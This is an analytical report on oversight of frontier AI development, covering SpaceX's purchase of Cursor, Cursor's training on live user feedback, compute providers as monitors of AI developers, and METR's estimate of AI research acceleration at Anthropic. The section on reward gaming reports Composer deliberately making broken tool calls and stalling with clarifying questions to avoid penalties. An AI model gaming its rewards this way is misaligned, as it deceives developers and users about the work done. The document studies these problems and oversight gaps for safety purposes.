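Nothing in the suppliers' contracts stops them from using records for safety. SpaceXSI reserves the right to monitor customers' use and to process what they submit for safety purposes, and Anthropic can require customers to answer questions about how they use Claude. Yet in all four disputes the stated reasons were mainly competition, scarce capacity, breach of contract and distrust. OpenAI came closest to a safety argument when it wrote that Astra brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used it. State of AI connects this with OpenAI's warning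 three weeks earlier that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. That concern is about what any customer, such as a bank or a hospital, might do with OpenAI's model, not about whether SpaceX runs its own AI research safely. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in these disputes that it had reported a rival's internal work to a regulator or a safety institute.

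A supplier that acts on these records for commercial reasons, by cutting off a rival, also stops collecting them. When Anthropic blocked xAI's engineers, it stopped receiving their requests and gave xAI a reason to build a tool that no supplier could see into. If Anthropic had let them continue, it would have kept its partial view of their work, but the public would probably never have heard about it.

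## SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

On 14 August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for about $60 billion in shares. SpaceX gained more than a million daily users and a method of training models on their reactions, which let Cursor release a new version several times a day. The two companies had been working together on model training since April, so some of their combined capabilities predate the purchase.

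### From partnership to merger

SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this as a transaction between companies under common control. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI in July. It now goes by SpaceXSI.

On 21 April SpaceX announced an agreement to either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the work the companies planned to do together, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). The purchase price was about 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue of about $2 billion. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), from Cursor's law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes both an option for SpaceX to buy the company outright and a partnership to accelerate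 model training. SpaceX could decline the option, but it would then owe the $10 billion, a sixth of the purchase price. Fortune (2026) also found a $1.5 billion termination fee for Cursor in SpaceX's prospectus.

SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, days after its stock-market listing, and signed a binding merger agreement. The Tribune's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor in $60 billion deal* (2026) reported that Cursor would survive as a wholly owned subsidiary under the agreement. The deal closed in August, after regulators cleared it. Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026) reports that each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares. The purchase price was $42.5 billion, according to SpaceX's accounts. Another $23.4 billion is in equity awards that employees earn by continuing to work there. Such awards are a normal way to keep staff after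 a merger, but employees who would lose shares by leaving may also hesitate to criticise the company in public.

SpaceX's shareholders get some information about Cursor's business. Ehsan reports that Cursor brought in $608 million between the closing and 30 September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year. Investors have little power to make SpaceX publish more than it chooses to or must. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing and planned to use the exemptions from some governance rules that Nasdaq gives companies with a controlling shareholder.

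### What each company lacked

Cursor had users but little computing power of its own. It built its coding model, Composer, on an open-source model, which cost less than training one from scratch, and it used infrastructure from an outside supplier, Fireworks, as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using about ten times the computing power that went into its latest Composer.

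xAI had the opposite problem. It owned enormous clusters, but few businesses used its products, and it had been through a series of job cuts and restructurings, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Its engineers had also lost access to Claude in January. Cursor offered a product that programmers already used all day, and a record of how they reacted to what an AI model wrote.

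Programmers can leave Cursor, however, and SpaceX would then lose their feedback. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that some companies are moving to open-source harnesses that send work to cheaper models, with claimed savings of up to 97%. Ehsan adds that many developers chose Cursor because it seemed neutral between models and may see the Grok name as a sign of lock-in. SpaceX therefore has a commercial reason to keep offering its rivals' models.

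### How programmers' reactions train Composer

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of coding models usually do this in simulated environments, where a program checks whether the model's code works. The simulation is never perfect. Federico Cassano, discussing Composer's training in the Sequoia Capital interview, said that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment. The programmer is harder still to simulate than the computer, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published in March 2026. Cursor's answer was to train on real sessions:

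1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users.
2. A programmer asks for a change, and Composer edits the code. The programmer keeps the edit, undoes it or sends a message complaining about it.
3. The editor records these reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from such sessions and converts the reactions into rewards.
4. Cursor calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and updates them.
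5. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become much worse.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and users' reactions to that version start the next round.

One round takes about five hours. Cursor first used the method on Tab, the model that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

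Speed matters because feedback is most useful when it concerns the version that Cursor is about to adjust. If the data came from a version several weeks old, the training would partly correct mistakes that the current one no longer makes, and Jackson and colleagues write that it would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Individual reactions are also unreliable, since a programmer may delete a good edit because the plan has changed. Cursor needs large batches for these errors to average out, and it needs a great many users to fill a batch within hours. A company with few customers could not run this loop, however large its computing cluster.

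The published gains are modest. In a test that gave some users the new version of Composer 1.5 and others the old one, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not state how many rounds of training this took, so readers can't tell from these figures how quickly the gains build up.

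### When the model games its rewards

A model in training learns whatever raises its reward, including things its developers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

Composer uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then escaped the penalty. Some invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt earns, on average,

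0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call originally earned 0, compared with −1 for a failed attempt, so the model would get more reward on average by making a broken call than by attempting any task where it had less than an even chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which also earn −1. An honest attempt now has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of success.

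In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions, since code it had not written could not lower its reward. The problem was harder to see because asking is often the right thing to do. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and the company changed the reward. A single customer would have seen only an agent that asked many questions. Cursor could see the trend because it had records from all its users, which is an advantage of one company running both the editor and the training.

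Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use gives a model more incentive to cheat but makes cheating less likely to succeed, because people who need working code accept less faulty code than an automatic score would. This is convincing for faults that programmers notice quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and a security hole may not be discovered for months. Until then, the edit counts as one the user kept. This training could therefore favour code that only looks right, and users' reactions alone would not reveal the problem.

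### Why an evaluation goes out of date

The shortest interval Cursor gives between new versions of Composer is five hours. At that rate, it could release 67 versions during a two-week outside evaluation, and the evaluators would be reporting on a model that most users no longer had. The real number may be much lower, but even one release a day would mean 14 versions.

Each version differs only slightly from the one before, so an evaluation remains useful after an update, but small changes can add up. Suppose a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and each update raises that rate by a hundredth of its value, to 1.01%, then 1.0201%. No ordinary test would detect a single step, but after 67 steps the rate would be 1% × 1.01^67, or about 1.95%, nearly double. A check for sudden regressions would miss this because it compares each version only with its predecessor. The remedy is to compare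 each new version with a fixed earlier one as well, and to repeat the full evaluation once the difference passes a set limit.

Cursor tests every version before release. The only test Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which measures coding ability. They mention other test suites but don't describe them, so those suites may or may not cover safety.

Rapid updating results from having users and a fast training system, and Cursor was doing it months before SpaceX bought the company. The purchase changes how many models SpaceX could apply the method to and how much computing power is available for it. SpaceX has not announced that it updates Grok this way. Its published test results for Grok apply to the final version of each release, and releases have been about a month apart.

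### Whose work the models learn from

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both disclose in a footnote that the models received extra training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve coding and agentic work. Besides finished code, workflow data could show what the programmer asked for, what the agent tried and which attempt the programmer accepted.

Neither card explains how SpaceX anonymises the data, which users it comes from or what a privacy setting would exclude. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss privacy settings, and Cursor didn't mention customers' data in its statement on joining SpaceX. A programmer therefore can't tell from these documents whether a particular session was used to train Composer, Grok, both or neither. Removing names and account numbers may not hide the source, because code often contains the names of internal projects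 and systems.

The exclusions matter for oversight as well as privacy. If large companies opt out and individual programmers don't, the models will learn mostly from individuals' work. If SpaceX's own engineers are included, the models will also learn from people who build AI. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations or types of work, and that training on real sessions is well suited to this. An AI company could use the same technique to train an agent to specialise in the company's own research. Cursor has not announced such a version for SpaceX.

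### Joint models before the merger closed

Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceX trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Both models are available to all Cursor users.

SpaceX released Grok 4.5 more than five weeks before its merger with Cursor closed, and Grok 4.6 two days before. The companies had therefore shared data and trained both models under contract, which is good evidence that a self-improvement loop of this kind does not require common ownership. But the contract was unusual because Cursor could expect either to become part of SpaceX or to receive $10 billion. A supplier without that prospect would probably have been slower to share the data that made its own product valuable.

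How much Cursor's data helped is unclear. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on CursorBench, compared with 66.7% for Grok 4.5 at the same effort setting. But SpaceXAI also trained the newer model for longer, used an improved training recipe and trained it on worked examples produced by Grok 4.5. The card does not compare versions trained with and without Cursor's data.

### AI research at SpaceX

SpaceX openly wants its models to help build their successors. Both model cards have a section called "R&D enablement". In the later one, SpaceXAI writes that models that contribute to their own training enable "further reinforcement of the model-training loop".

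SpaceX asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs Grok's chat service. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements, discarded those that brought no measurable overall gain, and submitted seven code changes. SpaceX now uses three of them, which together let the service read prompts 3.1% faster and write answers 1.5% faster. These gains are about as small as those AlphaEvolve brought to Gemini's training, and they make Grok cheaper to run but not more capable.

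The episode is nonetheless a documented case of internal deployment, which outsiders know about only because SpaceX chose to describe it. An unfinished model worked on a company's production code, probably before the public could use it, since the card appeared on the day of release.

SpaceX also tests its models on 29 tasks of the kind its engineers do when developing models, such as finding out why a training run is rewarding the wrong behaviour or repairing training infrastructure. The results in the later card include:

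| Model | Score on SpaceX's model-development tasks |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 61.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.6% |

The rise from Grok 4.3 is large, but the test has only 29 tasks, each worth about 3.4 points, so small differences mean little. Opus 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8, although it beat Opus 4.8 on every coding test in the card that included both models. SpaceX wrote the tasks and ran them in its own harness, which may suit Grok better than rival models. On another internal test, which involves writing faster code for the type of chip SpaceX trains on, Grok 4.6 scored 37.2% and Opus 5 scored 48.1%.

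A test of this kind measures what a model can do, not how much of SpaceX's research it does. The cards do not mention whether SpaceX's AI researchers use Cursor, how much of their code its agents write, or whether it has sped up their research. Some use is likely, because xAI's engineers were already working in Cursor in January. SpaceX has also announced that a small team used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite the editor in a few weeks, a job it had expected to take several months (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). That was product development, so it doesn't show how much the agents contribute to AI research. The lack of figures on research use isn't a sign that SpaceX is hiding anything, but without them outsiders can't tell whether that use is light or heavy.

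### Safety testing

SpaceX's AI division publishes more about safety than it did a year earlier. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). The Grok 4.5 model card is dated 14 July 2026, six days after the model's reported release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), while the Grok 4.6 card came out with the model.

SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), responses to users at risk of self-harm, and honesty. The results are mixed. Compliance with SpaceX's standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, a published test, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The model also lied under pressure more often, 1.9% of the time compared with 0.67%. All these rates are low, and they mostly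 concern what a customer might get from Grok.

Risks inside the company get less attention. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) had a section on loss of control, the danger that a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards have no such section, but under "Behaviors" they include tests of honesty and of the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, which bear on the same danger. Neither card assesses what could go wrong when SpaceX's staff give a model access to training code or clusters. SpaceX may have studied this without publishing the results. Its safety framework covers loss of control, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

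SpaceX reports the automation of AI research among its models' capabilities, next to engineering and office work. Its model cards set no level at which better results would call for extra precautions, whereas Google's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of automation.

Outsiders have tested some of SpaceX's claims. SpaceXAI gave a version of Grok 4.6 without its usual restrictions to unnamed evaluators, who confirmed the company's findings on cyberattacks. On biology, SpaceXAI refers readers to the methods and scores that the company LatchBio published. Neither card mentions a comparable outside check on the model's use in AI research.

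The merger has already slightly reduced independent testing. The coding results at the front of the Grok 4.6 card come from Cursor, which ran its own CursorBench on nine models and ranked Grok 4.6 first. Cursor was not neutral in August, since it had helped train Grok 4.6, but it was a separate company that also sold access to several of the lower-ranked models. Since the merger, the company that develops Grok has also owned the benchmark.

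## Anthropic renting computing power from SpaceX

Since May 2026, Anthropic has run part of its work on Colossus, the AI data centers of its rival SpaceX in Memphis, Tennessee. The lease lets an outside company observe a frontier developer, which doesn't happen when an integrated company uses its own data centers. SpaceX can tell how many of its chips Anthropic leases and roughly how heavily they are used, but normally not which model runs on them or for whom.

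### The lease

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* puts at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic was short of chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for 10 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok because network delays and mismatched chips caused problems when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Anthropic soon extended the lease to part of Colossus 2.

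Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies told investors about the terms:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December |
| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End | May 2029 | During 2029 |
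| Notice to cancel | 90 days, after the first three months | 90 days, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs, so Anthropic was paying roughly $3,850 a month for each, or $5.27 an hour.

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. Under the October terms, Anthropic could lose the first of these chips in early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May, a risk it wouldn't face if it owned them.

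The research institute Epoch AI's estimates for the whole Memphis campus in September are 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts of power for the computers alone (Heffernan, 2026, *Musk and Colossus*). The GPUs in the June terms would be nearly half of those chips. SpaceX uses the campus too. It wrote in its May prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents chips (quoted in Willison, 2026).

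### What a landlord can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what compute providers know about their customers. It draws on interviews with six providers and the privacy policies of several, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The table summarises its findings.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
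|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Partly, with false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, probably by running more slowly |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably by running more slowly |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Normally not | Already hidden from the provider |

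A provider can often infer the type of work from these records. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns, because each holds part of the model or part of the data, but they send little traffic to the internet. When a model serves customers, requests arrive and answers leave all day, and traffic rises and falls with demand.

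Software can make this distinction, at least in the laboratory. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, and these told apart ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers used only power data. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so classifying jobs in real data centers would be harder. Even 95% accuracy may be too low, since it means 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs, and a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

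None of these methods identifies which model is running. A provider that recognises a language model answering requests can't normally tell a released version of Claude from an unreleased one without looking at the customer's code or data. It also can't easily tell who is sending the requests, because those from paying customers and from Anthropic's researchers may both reach the cluster, and be answered, through Anthropic's own servers.

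Anthropic's lease also makes the billing records less useful. Hourly billing shows when a customer needed chips, but Anthropic pays a monthly fee for a block of capacity. The invoice would be the same whether the chips trained a new model, served customers or stood idle, so SpaceX would have to use power and network data to tell the difference. Colossus did not exist when Heim and colleagues did their interviews, and a customer this large may have negotiated stricter limits on what SpaceX records.

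### Compute providers as a reporting point

Heim and colleagues propose giving compute providers a role like the one banks have in preventing money laundering. A bank must know who its customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions, although it does not know what every payment is for. Compute providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records, check what customers tell them and, in some cases, cut customers off. The checking would work roughly as follows:

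1. The provider works out which of its hardware could train a frontier model and verifies the identity of anyone who rents that much.
2. The customer declares what it will use the hardware for.
3. The provider compares the declaration with its own records of chips, power and traffic.
4. If the two don't match, or the classification is uncertain, the provider asks the customer to explain.
5. If it still has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, it informs the regulator, which investigates and may order it to restrict the customer's access.

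The regulator would deal with a few large providers and their largest customers, and would not receive a constant stream of commercial data. Regulators could use the scheme to confirm that a company had reported its training runs honestly, which they otherwise mostly take on trust.

Its main weakness is that a customer can divide a training run among several providers so that no part looks large enough to report. Heim and colleagues compare this to people who split a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. They suggest that providers record how fast a customer computes as well as the total amount, and share information with one another. Anthropic normally uses several providers, which would look much like evasion to any one of them. Developers might also move to countries without such rules.

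Confidential computing could eventually reveal more. Some recent chips have a sealed area that can certify facts about a program without exposing it. A developer could use this to prove to a provider or regulator that it had run a particular safety test, and perhaps which model was running. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Even with these methods, a certificate that a certain model ran would not show whether a customer or an employee had used it.

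### The American rules

The United States began building part of such a scheme in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so Colossus 1 would have been well above it. Developers had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and the results of certain safety tests. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days.

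The order required compute providers to identify only their foreign customers and to report any who trained a model above the threshold. The Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules for this in January 2024. Under the order, SpaceX would have had to report Colossus, and Anthropic its own training runs, but SpaceX would not have had to report anything about Anthropic, because Anthropic is an American company. The order's compute thresholds also did not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside a company.

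President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Department of Commerce had finalized its rules. Those rules also drew on an order against cyberattacks that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation removed only part of their legal basis. Heim and colleagues had already concluded that the government would probably need new legal powers to extend the rules to American customers.

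### When developer and provider are one company

Heim and colleagues want their scheme to cover companies that supply their own computing power, so that a developer could not avoid it by calling its use internal. SpaceX would have to keep the same records on Grok as on Claude. In the third step of the procedure, SpaceX could compare Anthropic's declaration with power and traffic data that Anthropic does not control. This step would not be an independent check on Grok, because SpaceX would both write the declaration and hold the data.

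Vertical integration also makes enforcement harder. If a regulator ordered it, SpaceX could switch off a tenant's chips and rent them to someone else, but switching off Grok would stop SpaceX's own research.

Heim and colleagues write that such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because the cloud business and the AI business both gain from rapid progress. They recommend closer outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that keep the two businesses sufficiently independent. A government could make compliance a condition of operating a data center or buying advanced chips. Officials would have to do more of the checking themselves when a company is integrated.

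They apply the same warning to developers with close financial ties to their providers, and Anthropic's lease shows how a rental contract can create such ties. One customer, listed in SpaceX's accounts as Customer B, supplied 34.5% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Bloomberg reported in October that this customer was Anthropic. A provider has little reason to report a customer that supplies a third of its revenue. But SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily replace Anthropic, and as a rival it might benefit from an investigation into Claude. A regulator therefore could not take either a complaint from SpaceX or its silence at face value. SpaceX's records would still be useful, because a regulator with the power to demand them could compare them with Anthropic's own.

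### How many agents fit in one percent of a cluster

Compute providers are best at recognising large training runs, but internal use of a finished model needs far fewer chips. The number of agents a cluster can run at once is roughly

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second across all its requests, and each agent needs 50 tokens per second. One chip can then run 20 agents, and the whole cluster can run 2 million. One percent of the cluster, or 1,000 chips, can run 20,000.

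Both rates are assumptions, and real rates vary widely with the size of the model, the type of chip and the amount of text in the agent's context. If each chip produced only 200 tokens per second, the 1,000 chips would run 4,000 agents. If agents spent half their time waiting for tests, the same chips could serve about twice as many. Under any of these assumptions, a very small part of a cluster can support thousands of agents, though 20,000 agents would not do as much work as 20,000 engineers.

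At the June price, 1,000 chips would cost $3.85 million a month, or about $190 per agent. An owner pays no rent, but if other companies are waiting to rent the chips, using them internally means giving up that income. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has warned SpaceX's engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired. Still, $190 a month is unlikely to deter anyone from running an agent that can write software.

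Suppose Anthropic moved 1,000 of its rented chips from serving paying customers to running agents that work on its next model. SpaceX would see the same number of chips in use and receive the same fee. Colossus 1 uses about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, so the chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts before and after the move. They would still be running a language model that answers requests, so a classifier would probably put them in the same category. The traffic might change slightly, for example if agents read more text than customers do, but a new product could cause the same change.

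A training run above the old American threshold, by contrast, would occupy 60,000 chips for three months, and a provider would almost certainly notice it. Providers are therefore much better placed to oversee the creation of a powerful model than its later use inside the company. SpaceX would know little more about Anthropic's internal use of its models than an outsider knows about such use at a company that owns its cluster.

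### What satellites, permits and accounts reveal

Outsiders can track data centers without help from the companies that run them. Satellite images show buildings, power equipment and cooling units, and the cooling roughly indicates how much electricity the computers can use. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, identified sites for more than 9 of the roughly 13 gigawatts that SpaceX hopes to build in 2027, with 3.6 gigawatts already under construction. A company can't easily hide a new cluster this large, whether it plans to use the chips itself or rent them out.

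Power companies and permits provide further evidence, but data centers increasingly have their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts plans for 177 gigawatts of gas generation dedicated to data centers. When a site generates its own electricity, no utility measures its full consumption, so the site has one less outside observer. It may still need a permit for its turbines, which would indicate how much power it could use but not how much it uses each day.

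The same group estimated Anthropic's total power use by adding up the company's computing commitments, and calculated that this power use could cause 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028. No single supplier can make such an estimate from its own records, because it covers all of Anthropic's suppliers.

Renting makes the clearest difference in company accounts, because a lease appears in the books of two companies. SpaceX's filings after June did not name Anthropic, and outsiders learned the new price and notice periods from Anthropic's prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors points out that an amended prospectus disclosed $5.0 billion of spending on short-term computing power in the third quarter. SpaceX reported almost the same amount in revenue from Customer B. Neither filing connects the two figures, but together they support Bloomberg's report.

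Such figures are a rough guide to capacity. At June's price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 GPUs, more than Epoch AI counted on the whole Memphis campus in September. SpaceX may be adding chips quickly, charging more for newer ones, or both. Neither the accounts nor satellite images and turbine permits can show whether Anthropic has moved 1,000 chips from customers to researchers. But the accounts give outsiders two independent records of how much computing power changed hands. When SpaceX uses Colossus 2 to train Grok, there is no sale, so no second company has to report it.

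## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. This is an estimate of AI R&D acceleration, which is how many times faster AI research moves than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. METR could not have made the estimate from rent and power records, so its staff worked inside the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative.

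### What METR examined

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw measures of progress in the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR called this access unprecedented, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

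Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended heavily on data that Anthropic had collected. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion.

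Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. METR relies on donations and took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That is probably a greater threat to its independence than free use of the models, because METR can't do this kind of work without an invitation.

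### Measuring the pace

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on the same scale. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains, this makes it possible to estimate a model's score even if it has taken only some of the tests. In the simplest form of the method, a model with capability *c* taking a test of difficulty *d* can expect to get this share of the answers right:

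expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*c* − *d*))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model one point more capable than that scores 73%, one three points more capable scores 95%, and one four points more capable scores 98%. Going from three points to four is as large a gain in capability as going from zero to one, but it raises the score by only three percentage points, so a few badly written questions could hide it. Tests on which models score this high are called saturated. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure than earlier progress.

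The pace of progress is the number of points gained per year. Bot Mutiny reports several figures from METR's comparison of the pace since October 2025 with the pace before then.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
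| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made nearly two years of ordinary progress in twelve months at 1.9 times the old pace, but would have made only slightly more than one year's worth at 1.1 times. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a more informative measure of uncertainty than the confidence interval, which applies to only one way of doing the analysis.

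METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has accelerated less than it seems. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

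According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the trend had not changed apart from one jump. An outsider who tested every public model would therefore have underestimated the pace.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

A company can speed up research without AI's help by buying more chips, hiring more people or finding a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It also thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the first increase in pace, in late 2025.

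If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the pace has actually risen to only 1.4 times the old one, the same 80% share means AI has added about a third of the old pace.

An earlier change in the trend shows how hard it is to identify causes. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Developers had made several changes within a few months, including training more with reinforcement learning and using more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI could not separate their effects, and people could have made all of these changes without AI assistance.

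METR could ask Anthropic's researchers what had changed and study the company's internal measures, which gave it better evidence than benchmark trends. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon. So people still direct the research at Anthropic, but AI speeds it up by far more than Google's AlphaEvolve did when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

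### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten days, half of them spent coding and half on everything else, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting its results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, five days of coding shrink to 0.625 days. The project then takes 5.625 days, so research has become 10 ÷ 5.625 = 1.78 times as fast. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

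speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. With *p* = 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast, because the other five days remain even if coding takes no time at all. The limit rises quickly as AI takes on more kinds of work.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that part goes 8 times faster | Upper limit |
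|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.71 | 10 |

The example assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work, that researchers keep the same mix of coding and other tasks, and that the coding is as useful as before. Each assumption is open to dispute, and some errors would overstate the speedup while others would understate it.

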